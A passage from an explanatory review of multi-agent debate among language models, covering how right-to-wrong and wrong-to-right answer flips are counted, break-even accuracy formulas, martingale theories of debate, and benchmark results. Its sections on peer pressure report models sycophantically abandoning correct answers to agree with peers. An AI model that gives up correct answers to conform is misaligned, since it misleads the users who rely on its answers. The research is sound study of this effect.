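# How often debating language models switch from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right

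## How a debate runs and how answer flips are counted

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer from several large language models. The models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. The method spread after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a way to reduce factual errors and improve reasoning. Reading the other answers may lead a model to correct a mistake, but it may also lead a model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

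Researchers who have counted answer switches disagree about whether right-to-wrong or wrong-to-right switches are more common. Some of the disagreement comes from the models and questions they chose, and some from how they define the rate of right-to-wrong switches. There are several reasonable definitions, and the same debate can look harmful or harmless depending on which is used.

### The protocol

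An *agent* is one instance of a language model taking part in a debate. Its *peers* are the other agents whose answers it reads. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, lay out the usual procedure, which they follow from Du and colleagues:

1. Every agent receives the question and answers it alone. This is round 0. The response contains some reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the answer and score it.
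2. Every agent then receives the question again, together with its own last response and the last responses of its peers. The prompt used by Wynn and colleagues presents the peers' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer. If the responses are too long for the model to take in at once, a further model call shortens them.
3. Every agent writes a new response, which may keep the old answer or change it. One pass in which all agents answer is a *round*, and the exchange can run for as many rounds as the experimenter likes.
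4. After the last round the agents' final answers go to a majority vote, and the winner is the answer of the group.

Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds, as did Wynn and colleagues, whose agents were various mixtures of three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The loop has changed little since. *L-MAD* (2026) describes the same loop as the typical protocol before applying debate to legal reasoning, and *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) divides it into three replaceable parts: a rule for producing the first answer, a rule for updating it, and a rule for combining the final answers. Most variants alter one of these. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), for example, compares a simple vote with schemes in which agents rank the candidate answers, approve several of them, or divide 25 points among them.

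All the agents revise at the same time, and each reads what its peers wrote in the previous round. Two agents that disagree can therefore swap answers and still disagree.

In an invented example, three agents must work out what a $200 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20% and later raises the new price by 20%. Agent A correctly answers $192, because the cut brings the price to $160 and 20% of $160 is $32. Agent B answers $200, reasoning that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel. Agent C also gets to $160, but then adds $20 instead of 20% and answers $180.

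Each agent now reads the other two agents' answers. Agent A agrees that equal percentages cancel and changes its answer to $200. Agent B repeats A's calculation and changes its answer to $192. Agent C cites B's argument and changes its answer from $180 to $200.

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $192 | $200 | correct to wrong |
| B | $200 | $192 | wrong to correct |
| C | $180 | $200 | wrong to wrong |

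All three agents changed their answers in the exchange, but the number of right answers is still one. In round 0 no answer had a majority, but now the wrong answer of $200 has two votes. If B went back to $200 in another round, the debate would end in a *unanimous error*, with every agent giving the same wrong answer.

### The possible transitions

A *flip* is a change in an agent's final answer from one round to the next. A *harmful flip* is from correct to wrong, and a *beneficial flip* is from wrong to correct. Agent C made a *wrong-to-wrong flip*, which does not change accuracy. An agent that does not flip keeps either a correct answer or a wrong one.

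That makes five outcomes, but most transition tables have four cells because they record only whether the answer was right before and after. An agent that keeps the same wrong answer is therefore counted in the same cell as one that switches to another wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) labels that whole cell "persistent error". *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wrong-to-wrong arrow only for agents whose answer changed. The same symbol can therefore stand for different quantities in different papers. This problem doesn't arise on yes/no questions, because an agent that changes a wrong answer must switch to the right one.

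### Three ways to measure the same debate

Suppose 80 of 100 answers in round 0 are correct. After the debate, 10% of the correct answers have become wrong and 30% of the wrong answers have become correct.

| | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total afterwards | 78 | 22 | 100 |

One can simply count the flips. There are eight harmful ones and six beneficial ones, so harmful flips are in the majority.

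The *harmful flip rate*, h, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The *beneficial flip rate*, b, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. By this measure, the debate appears to favor correct answers, since a wrong answer is three times as likely to become correct as a correct answer is to become wrong.

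Or one can look at the net change in accuracy. Write p for initial accuracy. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, and a fraction b of them turn correct. The correct answers make up a share p, and a fraction h of them turn wrong. So

net change = (1 − p)b − ph

which here is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. This isn't a theory about how models behave. It is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of answers that someone has scored before and after.

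The three measures make the same table look unfavourable, favourable and mildly unfavourable, respectively. Terms also vary between papers. Zhang calls the two conditional rates the harm rate and the recovery rate, while Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them corruption and correction. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses "flip rate" for a share of all answers, right and wrong together, so its rates for the example would be 8% and 6% instead of 10% and 30%. *HCP-MAD* (2026) also tabulates transitions as shares of all answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) subtracts harmful from beneficial changes and reports the difference as δ. Comparing two published figures therefore requires knowing the denominator of each.

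A reader cannot work out the number of flips in each direction from accuracy alone. Reitich works through a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school arithmetic problems and went from 191 correct to 183. Nine answers were wrong at first. The loss of eight could mean eight harmful flips and no corrections, seventeen harmful flips and nine corrections, or anything in between, so the beneficial flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

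Groups of models can revise their answers at similar rates but differ in how often they lose a correct majority. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model on multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but the Llama groups lost 8.46% of their initially correct majorities, compared with 2.15% for the Sonnet groups.

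### The break-even accuracy

For fixed h and b, whether debate helps depends on how good the answers were at the start. The gain and the loss cancel when

(1 − p)b = ph

Moving the terms in p to one side gives b = p(b + h), and therefore

p = b / (b + h)

In the example, this is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. At that accuracy, the debate changes 7.5 of every 100 answers from wrong to right and 7.5 from right to wrong. With the same two rates, agents that start at 60% accuracy gain six percentage points, while agents that start at 90% lose six.

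The same condition determines how selective the agents must be, since accuracy rises only if b is more than p/(1 − p) times h. Reitich points out that this requirement rises steeply with p: b must exceed three times h when 75% of answers start out correct, and nineteen times h when 95% do. At 95%, an h above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if b is 100%, because there are so few errors to correct.

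A model can correct a larger share of its wrong answers than it loses of its right ones and still become less accurate, as happened in two experiments with simpler set-ups than a full debate. Zhang had Llama-3.1-70B review its own answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The model overturned 5.4% of its correct answers and corrected 35.0% of its wrong ones, a ratio of more than six to one. Because about 89% of its initial answers were correct, it needed a ratio above eight to improve, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, told GPT-4o-mini that a specialist assistant disagreed with its answer and supplied a short argument for the opposite one. The model corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its correct ones. Since 91.8% of its initial answers had been correct, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

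Multiplying h and b by the same factor does not change the break-even accuracy. *Stubbornness* is the tendency to keep an answer under disagreement, whether it is right or wrong. If the agents in the worked example were twice as stubborn, h would be 5% and b 15%, the break-even accuracy would still be 75%, and the loss would shrink from two points to one. Stubbornness changes the size of a debate's effect, but at a given starting accuracy only a change in the ratio of b to h can turn a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss.

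The rates h and b depend on which model reads which, on the questions and on the prompt, so the formula should not be used to forecast as if they were fixed traits of a model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 re-solve 500 arithmetic problems after reading worked solutions by a Mistral model, and then reversed the roles. Llama 3.2 changed 27% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 40% of its wrong answers. The Mistral model, reading Llama's solutions to the same problems, changed 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 80% of its wrong answers.

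### "Most flips are harmful" and "correct answers are easily overturned"

These two sentences sound alike, but the first compares the number of flips in each direction, while the second is about how many correct answers stay correct.

In the worked example, 8 of the 14 flips that change correctness are harmful, yet 90% of the initially correct answers survive. Conversely, most of these flips can be beneficial even when half of the initially correct answers are lost. Suppose only 20 of 100 answers start out correct, h is 50% and b is 25%. Then 10 correct answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become correct, so accuracy rises to 30%.

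The number of harmful flips depends heavily on how many answers were correct to begin with. Tang and Lin point out that on yes/no questions, if agents changed their answers regardless of whether they were right, the harmful share of flips would equal initial accuracy. A group that starts at 90% would show nine harmful flips for every beneficial one while being no more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Reitich's Llama 3.2 is a milder case. Of its 146 changes in correctness, 114 (78%) were harmful, even though its wrong answers were more likely to become right than its right answers were to become wrong.

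Wynn and colleagues report more changes from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct, so the debates lost more right answers than they gained. We can't tell from this alone whether h exceeded b.

The choice of denominator can also change the first claim. If 4 of the 14 answers that stayed wrong in the example had changed from one wrong answer to another, there would be 18 flips in total, and the 8 harmful ones would no longer be a majority.

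### Correction opportunity

When every agent is wrong in round 0, no agent can copy a correct answer from a peer. At least one must find it independently, which is harder than recognising a better solution that a peer has already given. An agent can do this while working through its peers' mistakes, and Du and colleagues report debates in which all the agents began wrong and finished right.

This limits b more than one might expect, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions. Hao and colleagues ran five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and examined the questions on which the agents disagreed. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that agents kept when asked to reconsider alone, 49.2% were cases where no peer had the correct answer, and only 11.3% were cases where a majority of peers had it. The agents were right about 37% of the time on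 these questions, so if their errors had been independent, a wrong agent would have had no correct peer only about 16% of the time.

A low b may therefore mean that agents ignore correct answers or that they seldom see any. If only 10 of the 20 wrong answers in the worked example belonged to agents with a correct peer, and all six repairs were among those 10, then agents who could have copied the right answer switched to it 60% of the time, twice b. The rate of switching from right to wrong needs the same adjustment, because an agent whose peers all agree with its correct answer has no wrong answer to copy. If 50 of the 80 correct answers belonged to such agents, and all eight losses were among the other 30, the rate for those 30 was 27%.

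The restricted rates are the right ones for testing whether agents favour truth over error when they see both. Hao and colleagues take this approach. They kept only questions with some disagreement, so every correct agent had at least one wrong peer, and they compared these agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. They also adjusted for *peer support*, the number of peers who gave the same answer as the agent, since an agent standing alone is in a different position from one with three peers who agree. The unrestricted h and b are the right rates for judging whether debate is worth running, because they include the cases where no peer could have corrected or misled an agent, which users will also encounter.

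### From single answers to the group's answer

Individual agents flip their answers, but a user usually sees only the group's vote. If two of three agents are correct, one harmful flip can make the group's answer wrong, while a beneficial flip by the third agent doesn't change the result. *Refining Over Resampling* notes that a net loss among individual answers need not lower accuracy after voting. Individual gains can also fail to raise it. In the GPT-4o debates of Hao and colleagues, agents who read their peers' full reasoning were individually more accurate than agents who reconsidered alone, but the majority vote was equally accurate in both cases.

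Li and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the full transition table for majority answers. Three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions, and their initial majority answer was correct on 152. During debate, six of these majorities became wrong (h is about 4%) and five of the 48 wrong ones became correct (b is about 10%), so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. These majority-level rates give a break-even accuracy between 72% and 73%, a little below where the group started.

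Anyone who uses debate to improve answers can run the same check on a sample of questions with known solutions. The danger is greatest where the model is already good, and there a before-and-after comparison may show a change of only half a point, making the debate appear to have had little effect. The same problem arises when models debate whether other models' answers are correct. In *SLMJury* (2026), three Qwen3-4B agents did this with 87.04% accuracy, compared with 87.81% for a single judge. The debate stopped if all three agreed on the right verdict at the start, so the losses fell on the contested items, which a second opinion is supposed to settle. On those items, the correct agent switched to its peers' verdict in 35–40% of cases.

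Refusing all revision is also risky. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 debates among copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, keeping the first majority answer every time. This policy would have saved 251 correct answers that the debates overturned, but it would have blocked 804 corrections. It would make sense only for a user who considers losing a correct answer more than about 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction.

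## What mathematical models predict about the balance of flips

The formula for the net change in accuracy takes h and b as given. A mathematical theory of debate derives them from an assumption about how agents respond to their peers. Researchers can then compare their counts with how flips would divide if debate favoured neither right nor wrong answers.

### A debate with no drift

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with each answer's probability equal to its share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights as parameters, then draws an answer from those probabilities.) The randomness represents how a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

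After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every vote it reads for that answer, including its own. If it reads two votes for B and one for C, it adds two to B and one to C. The reasons peers give don't affect the weights.

Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong ones, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Of the three answers they give, 1.8 will be correct on average. The expected weight on the correct answer is then 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, out of a new total of 8, which is 60% again. With a total weight of S, a belief p in the correct answer and n answers to read, the general form is

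(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

In any particular debate, the belief rises to 75% if all three agents are right and falls to 37.5% if all three are wrong, but these movements average out to zero. A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another. When the agents differ, the result can still hold for their pooled belief, provided they all have the same total weight and all read one another. It can fail when agents read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the two at the ends read only the middle one. Each starts with a weight of 1 out of 2 on the correct answer. If only the first agent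 answers correctly, their beliefs become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent now reads agents whose average belief is 38.3%, so its expected belief falls from 40% to 39.4% in the next round.

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and called the curves "essentially flat". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Chance is unlikely to explain that fall, because even if belief had started at 50% on each of the 126 questions and ended at 0 or 100%, the average would typically move by only about 4.5 percentage points.

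The curves also appear to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, and a vote among five agents before any debate got 99%, yet the first point on the arithmetic curve is 54.0%. If that point does come after one exchange, the test leaves out the largest change. Answers that the scoring program failed to extract may account for part of the drop. A second check, on formal logic, repeated individual rounds five times each, and average accuracy moved by little more than two points. It is therefore safer to use the theory to define neutral debate than to describe what language models do.

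### Neutral debate does not mean equal rates

If expected accuracy stays constant, harmful and beneficial flips must be equally common, which is the same break-even condition. At 80% accuracy, the rate at which agents correct wrong answers (b) must then be four times the rate at which they abandon right ones (h). For example, an agent that abandons 5% of its right answers must correct 20% of its wrong ones to break even. Here the condition follows from a theory in which agents cannot recognise a correct argument and drift toward common answers. When accuracy is high, the common answer is usually right, so a wrong agent reads more right answers than a right agent reads wrong ones.

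Equal rates are neutral in a different sense, because agents change their answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. On yes/no questions this pulls accuracy toward 50%, as Tang and Lin's remark about the harmful share of flips implies. If b is twice h at 80% accuracy, a researcher could accurately report either that agents favour the truth, by comparison with equal rates, or that debate is losing correct answers, by comparison with the martingale.

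The martingale result applies to individual agents, and a group's majority vote can become less accurate even when its members do not. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If all five then adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, each is still right 60% of the time and the flips balance, but the accuracy of the vote falls to 60%. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting, rather than debate, accounts for most of the gain from using several agents.

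### Several rounds at fixed rates

If h and b stayed the same in every round, accuracy would follow

p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − h) + (1 − p(t))b

If 10% of right answers turn wrong each round (h) and 30% of wrong answers turn right (b), accuracy goes from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, then about 76.1%, and approaches 75%. Each round multiplies the distance from 75% by 1 − h − b, or 0.6. A group that starts at 60% climbs toward the same level, reaching 66% and then 69.6%. The end point is the break-even accuracy, b/(b + h), regardless of the starting accuracy. In the martingale model, by contrast, expected accuracy stays at its starting value.

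Fixed rates are unrealistic because the easiest corrections tend to come first. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 60% chance of being corrected in each round and the other half have none. Then b is 30% in the first round but only about 17% in the second, because the agents cannot fix most of the wrong answers that remain. Choi and colleagues ran a version of debate in which any agent that gave a correct answer had to keep it, which sets h to zero. With a fixed b, accuracy would have risen steadily toward 100%, but the Qwen2.5-7B groups scored 65.9% on formal logic after two rounds and only 68.3% after five.

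Agents also stop flipping once they agree. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran twelve-round debates among three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Agents that disagreed at first converged quickly, and their agreement became more persistent as the debate went on. Fixed rates instead imply that agents keep flipping in both directions, even after accuracy has settled. The weighted model of Choi and colleagues has a similar problem. As the total weight grows, each round changes an agent's belief less, and the belief usually settles short of certainty. The agents keep drawing their answers at random from their beliefs, so they never stop disagreeing.

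### When the majority attracts the minority

In Choi and colleagues' theory, each additional peer adds the same weight. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, predict a stronger pull toward the majority. They assume that an agent infers an underlying idea, or *latent concept*, from the question and its peers' responses, and that its answer then depends only on this concept and the agent's own parameters. Each response makes some concepts more plausible and others less so, and these effects multiply together.

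For example, suppose the question alone makes the right concept ten times as plausible as a wrong one, and each mistaken response is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. After three mistaken responses, the right concept is still favored 10 to 8. After four, the wrong one is favored 16 to 10, and after ten, 1,024 to 10. The calculation treats each response as independent evidence, even if ten copies of a model made the same mistake for the same reason.

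Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows without limit, the chance that a round of debate changes the concept the agents find most likely falls to zero. They also prove that as the number of responses pointing to one concept grows without limit, that concept alone determines an agent's next answer, regardless of the question or any dissenting responses. Both results hold whether or not the majority is right. Their third theorem is that a group's final accuracy falls as more of its agents share the same misconception. None of the three results gives a flip rate for the groups of three or five agents that most experiments use.

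The balance of flips then depends on how often the majority starts out right. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, their errors are independent, and a lone dissenter always joins the other two. The last row of the table shows this case alongside the two kinds of neutrality.

| How agents change their answers, starting at 80% accuracy | h | b | Harmful flips per 100 answers | Beneficial flips per 100 answers | Accuracy afterwards |
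|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often whether right or wrong (here 10%) | 10% | 10% | 8 | 2 | 74% |
| No drift (here with h at 5%) | 5% | 20% | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Lone dissenter joins the majority | 4% | 64% | 3.2 | 12.8 | 89.6% |

If three agents answer independently with 40% accuracy and a lone dissenter always switches to the majority answer, there are 14.4 harmful flips and 9.6 beneficial ones per 100 answers, and accuracy falls to 35.2%. Even a model with 80% overall accuracy can have a set of questions that nearly all its copies get wrong, and following the majority on those questions does harm. In all these cases, the majority vote is the same as it would have been without a debate.

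An experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o follows majorities more than proportionally. They gave an agent four peers and controlled how many were correct. The agent answered correctly in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents adopted answers in proportion to how many peers gave them, the last three figures would be 25%, 50% and 75%, a shallower increase than the one observed. The theory of Choi and colleagues would make the increase shallower still, because it also gives weight to the agent's own prior belief.

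*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a theory of social dynamics from physics to predict that a group of agents abruptly develops a collective bias once their conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on noise, such as the randomness in how a model samples its words. Near such a threshold, a small change in settings could greatly alter the balance of flips.

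### Replies to the no-drift result

Several papers change one of Choi and colleagues' assumptions so that the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round, which makes the process a *submartingale*.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the confidence the agent states, instead of counting all answers equally. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones in the example of three agents at 60%, expected belief would rise to about 66% after one round. The proof requires confidence to correlate positively with correctness. If agents were more confident when wrong, expected belief would drift downward. The paper also considers starting with a more diverse set of answers, which raises the initial chance of success but doesn't create drift in later rounds.

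*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) drops the symmetry between agents. One agent leads and decides what to accept, while the others offer criticism. Without symmetry, zero drift is no longer guaranteed, and the drift can be upward or downward. It was slightly downward for the middle agent in the line of three. The paper proves a gain only under further assumptions.

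*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) considers creative writing, which has no fixed list of answers. A judge scores each text on a continuous scale and there are no matching answers to count, so the theorem does not apply. Debate could therefore improve the texts, but this argument does not prove that it does.

*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most elaborate reply to the no-drift result. The proof of that result does not need agents' errors to be independent, although the paper describes it as if it did. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the agents' chances of being right, even when their errors are strongly correlated. The paper's method instead drops the equal weighting of agents. Each agent predicts what its peers believe, and agents that predict well gain influence over the final answer. The rationale is that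 someone who knows the right answer to a trick question often also knows which wrong answer other people will give, while those who fall for the trick expect everyone to agree with them.

Suppose, with the settings used in the experiments, that four agents are certain of a wrong answer and expect everyone to agree, while a fifth is certain of the right answer and expects the other four to be wrong. The fifth agent scores 1 because it predicts its peers perfectly, and the others each score 0.875 because they don't foresee the dissenter. After two rounds the fifth agent has 2.7 times the weight of each of the others, which isn't enough to outvote all four. After three rounds it has 4.5 times the weight, and the right answer wins.

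No agent flips in this example, and the proof also holds the agents' beliefs fixed and changes only their weights. It therefore shows how a group's answer can improve, but it doesn't predict h or b. The proof assumes that the agent with the right answer is consistently better at predicting the others. But the score depends only on how well an agent predicts its peers, so a lone agent that is wrong but knows the others disagree with it would also gain influence.

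Liu and colleagues tested the method on questions that a single agent had answered correctly in fewer than 40% of trial runs. With it, GPT-4o-mini averaged 43.3% across six benchmarks after three rounds, compared with 28.6% for ordinary debate and 19.0% for voting. (The paper's main table gives the average as 49.9%, which does not match the six scores beside it.) Ordinary debate did better than voting on questions where the majority was usually wrong, which a pure pull toward the majority cannot explain. The agents may have learned something from their peers' arguments or benefited from a second attempt. The gain does not show that b exceeded h, since few of the initial answers were right.

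## Counting flips in ordinary debates

These theories don't settle which kind of flip is more common. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary debates, where agents read what their peers wrote, without anything planted by the experimenter. Debate usually lowered accuracy when small models answered general-knowledge questions, but raised it sharply when mixed teams of newer models solved logic puzzles. It lowered accuracy slightly when small models judged other models' answers.

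### Three small models on three benchmarks

Wynn and colleagues chose benchmarks that test different abilities. CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems with numerical answers. Their models differ widely in ability. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. In the same order, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral-7B scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, each on 100 questions per benchmark with five random seeds. They compared a majority vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

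| Group | CommonSenseQA, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) | GSM8K, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 1 Llama, 1 Mistral | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
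| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. On average, it fell by 3.4 percentage points on both CommonSenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be noise. Only seven, five losses and two gains, exceed twice the combined standard error of the two scores. Those five losses all occurred in groups with at least one Mistral agent. No single CommonSenseQA result passes this test, but the fact that accuracy fell in all ten comparisons suggests a small real loss.

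The same group of models can gain on one task and lose on another. One Llama and two Mistrals lost 12 points on MMLU but gained 3.8 on GSM8K. One plausible reason is that an agent can rework a peer's arithmetic line by line but has little to check in a claim about everyday knowledge. Wynn and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the results, because two Llamas and a Mistral lost 6.8 points on the same arithmetic problems.

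These scores also put limits on h and b for the groups' answers. When one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, they lost at least 30% of their initially correct group answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. Because fewer than half of the answers were initially right, the net loss also means that h was more than 1.5 times b. For the three Mistrals on MMLU, the minimum ratio is almost two.

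By contrast, a group of one GPT and two Llamas improved on GSM8K, from 88.4% with voting to 92.8% after debate. The group corrected at least 38% of its wrong answers. At that starting accuracy, b (the share of wrong answers corrected) must have been more than 7.6 times h (the share of right answers lost) for the score to rise. But GPT-4o-mini, the group's best member, scored 93.2% alone, so debate only brought the group up to about that level, a much smaller achievement than the gain over voting suggests. On MMLU, a group of one GPT and two Mistrals ended at 58.8%, about 24 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

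The initial vote in that last group is an odd baseline. On GSM8K, a correct majority needs at least one Mistral agent to be right. The two Mistrals are each right 34.2% of the time, so at least one is right on at most 68.4% of questions, yet the group's initial vote was right on 90.2%. The vote must therefore often have been right without two agents agreeing on the right answer. Either the answers split three ways and the tie went to GPT-4o-mini, or the scoring program discarded unusable Mistral answers. A wrong-to-wrong flip can then make the group wrong, because two Mistrals that settle on the same wrong answer during the debate outvote GPT-4o-mini even if it keeps its right answer.

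The scoring program may also explain part of the collapse on MMLU. Three Mistral agents ended at 24.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. Agents that merely follow their initial majority don't change the result of the vote, so something else must have lowered the score, possibly badly formatted answers.

### Which agents abandoned correct answers

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents from round to round. Most agents that started with a wrong answer stayed wrong. Harmful flips outnumbered beneficial ones overall, and still did in the second round, when some agents gave up correct answers they had kept in the first.

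Wynn and colleagues attribute these late losses to social pressure. This pressure can grow even if an agent's susceptibility stays the same. In the first round, a correct agent may face two peers who give different wrong answers. If one peer then adopts the other's answer, the correct agent faces two peers who agree with each other in the next round.

Agents switched from right to wrong answers most often when no peers agreed with them, and less often as more peers did. The size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers far more often than GPT-4o-mini or Mistral-7B. Mistral was by far the weakest of the three on those problems, so low ability doesn't by itself make an agent quick to abandon a correct answer.

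Peer support may help explain why the choice of partners matters so much. If we assume for simplicity that agents' errors are independent, GPT-4o-mini would have no correct partner on about 44% of the MMLU questions it answers correctly when debating two Mistrals, and on about 20% when debating two Llamas. This fits the results, in which debate lowered the score of the group with Mistrals by 7 points and raised that of the group with Llamas by 3.

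The link between isolation and flipping doesn't prove that isolation causes agents to flip. When no peer shares an agent's correct answer, the question is usually hard, and agents' answers to hard questions are less stable anyway. To separate the effect of isolation from that of difficulty, an experimenter would have to vary peer support while holding the question and the agent's initial answer fixed.

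### A promised payoff for correct answers

One suspected cause of harmful flips is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever it is talking to. Wynn and colleagues tried to counteract it with an idea from political science. Party loyalty distorts people's answers to factual survey questions less when they are paid for correct answers. The researchers therefore told each agent in its prompt that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. In the debate rounds, they asked the agent to analyse all the solutions and give an updated answer that would maximise its payoff.

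The prompt did not significantly reduce harmful flips at any level of peer support, and in many cases their number increased.

This result counts against the idea that agents recognise the right answer and would keep it if they had a reason to. But a payoff for being right doesn't help an agent tell which answer is right, so an agent convinced by its peers' mistaken solution should still switch to earn the payoff. The result doesn't rule out sycophancy either, since a sentence in a prompt may be too weak to override a habit learned in training, and the agents never received a payoff or any further training. Both versions of the prompt also asked for an "updated answer", which may itself encourage switching.

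### Logic puzzles with mixed teams

Wu, Li and Li (2025) report very different results in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* They used puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The solver must work out each player's role from what the players say. For instance, a player who says "I am a knave" must be a spy, because a knight who said it would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth.

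Each agent first proposes a role for every player. The agents then debate the players' roles one at a time, stating whom they agree with and why. After discussing each player, every agent submits a revised solution to the whole puzzle. At the end, the agents vote on each role, and GPT-5 breaks ties as a supervisor. The standard team consisted of GPT-5-nano, Qwen-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Other teams included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-flash or GPT-4.1-mini.

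| Number of players | Agents before → after (%) | Group before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.33 → 77.11 | 17.33 → 69.33 |
| 6 | 27.11 → 55.56 | 6.00 → 46.67 |
| 8 | 22.66 → 44.89 | 3.33 → 36.00 |

These gains are much larger than any in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues. The individual agents' scores are a better guide than the group scores, because GPT-5's tie-breaking may have raised the final group scores. The group also starts with a lower score than its average member, perhaps because a vote that left any player without a majority counted as a failure. On the four-player puzzles, 64.7% of the agents' solutions were wrong at first, and the share that were right rose by 41.8 points, so at least 65% of the wrong solutions must have become right. On the eight-player puzzles, the minimum is 29%.

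Two features of the design favour correction. Accuracy was low at the start, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose. The agents also revised their full solution after every player, so a four-player puzzle gave them at least four further attempts. They might have improved with those attempts even without reading one another's responses.

#### Starting positions and what followed

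Before every discussion of a player, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent's answer was correct or wrong, and whether it was in the majority, in a minority, or one of several answers with no majority. This gives six starting positions, each of which could lead to a correct or a wrong answer after the discussion.

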